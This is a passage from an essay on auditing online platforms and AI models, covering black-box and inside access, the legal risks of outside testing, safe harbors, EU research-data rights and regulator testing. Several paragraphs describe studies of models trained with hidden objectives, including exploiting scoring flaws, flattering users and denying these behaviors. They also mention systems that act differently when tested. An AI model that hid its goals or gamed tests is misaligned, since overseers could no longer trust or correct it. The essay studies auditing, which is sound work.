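Outside auditors of AI models face similar limits when they can only send a model requests and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this access leaves too much unexamined. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers.

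An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a request would alter the answer, and use this to search for requests that produce harmful outputs instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also called for access to information about how the company built the model, including the training data and the company's own test results, which would help auditors decide where to look. Companies worry that such access could expose their secrets, so the researchers proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards.

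Random tests can miss rare errors, which supports their argument. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in 10,000, an auditor must try 29,956 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the model does so only when a request contains a particular phrase, random requests may never reveal it. A system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

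Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded an algorithm auditing company, has replied that black-box access is enough to find harm. Her position is strongest where the harm lies in the outputs. To test whether a hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men, an auditor can submit matched applications and compare the decisions. The program's weights might help explain a difference, but the rejected applicants can show that it treated them worse without that explanation.

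O'Neil's claim is about finding harm, while Casper and colleagues are more concerned with harm an audit might miss. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur connect these concerns by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the system complies with a rule, much as a criminal court presumes innocence, and looks for evidence strong enough to reject that presumption. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that whether they need more depends on what the audit has to establish.

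In the Israeli experiment, one removal of a lawful video is enough to reject the claim that a website never makes such mistakes. Rejecting the claim that it makes them less than 1% of the time takes a much larger sample. Uploads cannot show whether the company knew about the mistakes and ignored them, so the auditor needs internal records to find that out.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared kinds of access directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This result favors Casper and colleagues, but only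 one team lacked inside access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

In *AuditBench*, a larger experiment from 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate many varied requests. Inside access is evidently of limited use without good methods for exploiting it. But the researchers had planted a behavior in every model, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model has to decide whether the model is sound or the search was too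 weak.

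## Whether outsiders may lawfully test platforms and AI models

Someone who tests a platform may break several laws as well as the platform's own rules. In the Israeli experiment, the researchers uploaded other people's material and sent complaints about videos they knew were lawful. Perel and Elkin-Koren discussed the legal risks near the end of their 2017 article. Since then, US law, or at least criminal law, has become much more lenient toward people who break a website's terms, but most of the other risks remain.

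### Copyright in the clips and false notices

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their works and to display or perform them in public, so uploading someone else's song infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Testers can ask the owner for permission, though Perel and Elkin-Koren recognized that they may not get it. Without permission, their best defense is fair use, which they may have to argue in court. Israel's Copyright Act of 2007 has a fair use provision much like the American one, and research is among the purposes it lists. A test clip that earns nothing, attracts almost no viewers and stays up for only a few weeks does little harm to the market for the song, which is a good argument for fair use.

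Some tests avoid the problem. A tester can look for false positives using only lawful clips. A tester can also check whether a filter catches copies of a song by getting permission to upload one from a musician whose recordings are in the database. The permission doesn't affect the test because the filter compares recordings and doesn't check licenses.

Sending false takedown notices is riskier. A US notice must include a statement of good faith, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York listed among the requirements in a 2025 ruling. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have the owner's authority to complain. Section 512(f) makes anyone who knowingly sends a materially false notice liable for damages.

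Randazza argues in *Lenz v. Universal* that section 512(f) has failed to protect fair use, because a sender who considers fair use and then complains anyway faces no liability. That weakness doesn't help testers, because they know their notices are false, whereas a careless record company can say it believed its notice. The damages would probably be small, since the uploader is part of the test and the platform loses only some staff time, but perjury is a crime.

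Perel and Elkin-Koren ran their study under Israel's notice-and-takedown rules, which do not require such a declaration. An American tester could leave out the notices and study only the upload filter, but would not learn how the platform handles complaints.

### Terms of use and computer crime

Researchers must accept a platform's terms of use before they can open an account and upload a video. Perel and Elkin-Koren cited Facebook's terms, under which users promised to do nothing "unlawful, misleading, malicious, or discriminatory". Posting a clip while posing as an ordinary user is arguably misleading. The platform can close the account, which ends the test, or sue for breach of contract. A few uploads would cause the platform little damage, but even a weak lawsuit is expensive for a researcher to defend.

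In 2017 testers also had to worry about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to use a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also allows civil lawsuits, as Ohm points out in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. *Digital Gatekeepers* compares courts' use of such laws to trespass law, with the platform as a landowner who decides who may enter. If the terms of use define what is authorized, lying on a sign-up form counts as hacking. The US government had sometimes read the law that way, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website. Perel warned the 2017 conference that tinkering might count as unlawful intrusion, IPKat reports.

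A group of academics, including Christian Sandvig, had already challenged the law in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, later renamed *Sandvig v. Barr*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They wanted to give employment websites false information to test whether the sites discriminated by race or gender, and they argued that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech. In March 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act, so the planned research would not violate it. He dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question, and his decision did not bind other courts.

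The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a license plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. People exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

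The Justice Department went further in its May 2022 charging policy. It told federal prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. It also told them not to charge people for good-faith security research. That protection is less useful to someone testing a copyright filter, because wrongly blocking a parody is not a security flaw. The department can change its policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

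Contract law is now the larger obstacle. In April 2022, hiQ Labs, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, persuaded a federal appeals court that this probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That November, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. A few test uploads are very different from commercial copying, but the case shows that a tester who does not violate the anti-hacking law can still be liable for breach of contract. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers both risks, along with copyright and the rules on technical protection.

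### Technical protection, trade secrets and fraud

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and supplying tools for doing so. Breaking the encryption on a platform's source code could violate it. Uploading a video through the platform's upload page doesn't circumvent any such measure, so most tinkering falls outside the ban. Perel and Elkin-Koren discussed the section's exemption for encryption research, but a test of a copyright filter would rarely qualify.

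US trade secret law has long allowed people to work out a secret by reverse engineering, and a 2016 federal statute expressly permits it. A platform may treat the length of match that triggers a block as a secret, but a tester who uploads clips of different lengths and infers the threshold has not stolen it. If the terms of use prohibit reverse engineering, however, the platform can sue the tester for breach of contract.

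*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes another legal risk, which the anti-hacking rulings did not remove. Researchers often have to pose as someone else, and US wire fraud and identity theft laws punish some kinds of deception. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so a tester who only wants to see whether a platform removes a clip has a good defense. A tester who uses a real person's identity, or obtains paid services under a false name, is at greater risk.

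### The ethics of deceiving a platform

Warning a platform can ruin a test, because staff may then treat the test clips with unusual care. Perel and Elkin-Koren therefore accepted some deception, but only as much as the study needed and with an explanation of its purpose afterward. According to Copyright Evidence, an Israeli university ethics committee approved their experiment, and the researchers told the platforms at the end that they had been part of a social science study.

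Debriefing means telling subjects about a study afterwards. *Bartleby* (Zong and Matias, 2022) reports that some researchers want debriefing to include a chance to opt out of the study. That makes sense for private individuals, but it would spoil an audit, because the platforms that had removed lawful videos would have the most reason to withdraw. A better rule would let a platform respond to the findings before publication but not suppress them.

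The ethical case is much weaker when the test deceives members of the public. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a study in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated comments in a Reddit forum under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The researchers said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), objected that nobody had asked the participants for consent, but accepted that some questions in psychology and sociology can't be studied scientifically any other way.

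A clip of a singing toddler is unlikely to hurt anyone who sees it, but violent or hateful test material could upset viewers and moderators. A false notice also wastes an employee's time. Testers can reduce these harms by choosing harmless clips, uploading few of them and deleting them afterwards.

### Safe harbors and the platforms' objections

Approval from an ethics committee doesn't prevent a lawsuit. IPKat reports that Perel called for a research safe harbor in her 2017 talk. A safe harbor is a legal or contractual promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. A white paper published by Columbia University proposes a statutory version for journalists and researchers who study platforms, if they respect users' privacy. According to the paper, fear of liability has led some of them to weaken or abandon their investigations. US senators included a safe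 harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill they introduced in December 2022 and again in June 2023, but neither Congress passed it.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ended a study of Instagram under pressure from Facebook, Instagram's owner. In 2020 it began asking volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them, and about 1,500 people did. The first results suggested that Instagram favored pictures of people showing bare skin, which Facebook disputed. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project violated its terms. It also raised data protection concerns because the add-on collected other people's posts too. AlgorithmWatch closed the project that July and deleted the data, saying it could not risk a fight with a company of Facebook's size. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue.

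The following month Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who had asked volunteers to share the advertisements they saw. One of them was Laura Edelson, whose ban is the subject of Reimagining the Internet's *Before Laura Edelson was the DOJ’s chief antitrust technologist*. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency replied that the agreement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

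Facebook had some reason to be cautious about privacy. The academic Aleksandr Kogan had used a personality quiz to collect data on as many as 87 million of its users and had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Privacy is a serious concern when a tool gathers posts by people who never agreed to take part, but a very minor one when testers upload their own clips.

Platforms also cite security and abuse as reasons to ban testing. A researcher's fake account looks much like a scammer's, and a safe harbor that anyone could claim would help scammers too. So it should have conditions, such as limits on the number of uploads and a duty to report security weaknesses privately before publishing them. But Cofone and Strandburg suspect that self-interest motivates secrecy, and it may also motivate bans on testing, so an independent body would be better placed than the platform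 to decide who qualifies.

### What European researchers may obtain

The European Union has given researchers a right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates if about a tenth of the EU's population uses them each month. There are two ways to obtain data:

- **Public data:** Eligible researchers, including some at nonprofits, may collect or request information that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, in real time where that is technically possible.
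- **Internal data:** Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted may obtain data that the public cannot see. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to fundamental rights. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

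The Commission's detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025. They mention archives of moderated content and the results of a platform's own A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a feature. A researcher with such an archive could randomly sample real videos that a filter had blocked and estimate how many were lawful, which a tinkerer with a few test clips cannot do.

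However, Article 40 entitles researchers only to records of what happened. It does not give anyone a right to experiment, for example by opening fake accounts or posting test clips in breach of a platform's terms. Researchers also have to trust that the records are complete, whereas a tester who had uploaded known clips could check whether the blocked ones appeared in the archive. In *Paving the Way for the Right to Research Platform Data*, Iramina, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2023) proposed legal immunity, in appropriate circumstances, for researchers whose access to data goes beyond what the EU's rules strictly cover.

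Even researchers with official access may find the conditions hard to meet. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok’s API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* criticizes the terms of TikTok's research interface and adds that YouTube makes researchers refresh their data every 30 days. If a video disappears before a refresh, others may be unable to reproduce the study.

The Commission has started to enforce the right to public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers, partly through terms that forbade eligible researchers to scrape public data. A platform therefore cannot always rely on its terms to keep researchers out.

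The European Commission has moved faster on users' complaints against Meta than on outside monitoring. On November 30, 2026, it made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). It is still investigating Meta's lack of an effective tool for independent groups to follow public debate and elections in real time. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the Commission does not yet consider Meta's assurances on that point solid enough.

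### Testing AI models

Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly designated services have four months to comply, so the duties begin around December 2026. Researchers will then be able to seek data on the risks ChatGPT poses in the EU, but whether they may test the model will still depend largely on the developer's terms.

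Those terms leave room for ordinary questions, such as asking a chatbot for career advice under two different names. Testing for dangerous behavior is more likely to break the rules. OpenAI's terms prohibit bypassing its protective measures. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, prohibits jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) without the company's authorization. Both companies have programs for approved testers, but a developer that chooses its own testers can leave out its harshest critics. Models with downloadable weights avoid part of the problem, because researchers can run them on their own computers without an account that the developer could close.

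In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Protecting accounts matters at least as much as preventing lawsuits, since a developer can end a test in seconds by closing an account. Independent bodies, such as universities, would help decide who gets access so that developers couldn't pick only friendly researchers.

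In 2025, Longpre and colleagues expanded the plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs, and a shared center that would pass reports to every affected developer. The center would help because a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

Other researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law to study bias and other problems in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress followed the office's advice and refused. The office accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles came from companies' control over their services rather than from section 1201. This reasoning suggests that the section's ban rarely applies to people who only send requests to a model. It also means that companies could still have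 closed those people's accounts if the exemption had been granted.

### Testing by regulators

A regulator with the right powers would not need a safe harbor. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, a 2024 Georgetown University paper by Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, proposes that US agencies send test inputs to private systems and watch the results, for example to detect discriminatory advertising. It also proposes forbidding companies to evade or corrupt such tests. Volkswagen showed why this is necessary when it programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. A platform that identified a tester's accounts could cheat in the same way.

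If a test revealed discrimination but not its cause, the agency could demand code, training data and internal messages. Where mistakes could be especially dangerous, as with voting machines or power grids, it could require everything needed to reproduce the system's behavior. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand access to them, including to their source code.

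Elkin-Koren co-signed a second Georgetown paper, published in July 2026 in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Its co-signers support the proposals overall, but not necessarily every idea. The paper argues that agencies cannot see enough of what happens inside companies to prove a case in court. Its proposals would create the capacity to produce evidence fit for trial and let agencies order companies to redesign harmful products.

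But regulators can fail too. Cohen and colleagues write that US agencies lack money and staff, and that the second Trump administration has essentially dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees financial companies. They warn that when only one agency polices an industry, lawbreakers can be effectively immune if it decides not to act. The Regulatory Review, which prefers official audits to public disclosure, concedes that these audits are only as good as the agency's ability to interpret what it receives.

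These weaknesses are a reason to protect outside testers even where regulators have strong powers. The 2024 Georgetown paper proposes requiring agencies to involve journalists, academics and affected communities in their monitoring, and setting up a public institute to secure researchers' access to company data. But testers who rely on an agency for access may lose it when the agency changes its priorities. A legal safe harbor would let them continue without the agency's help.
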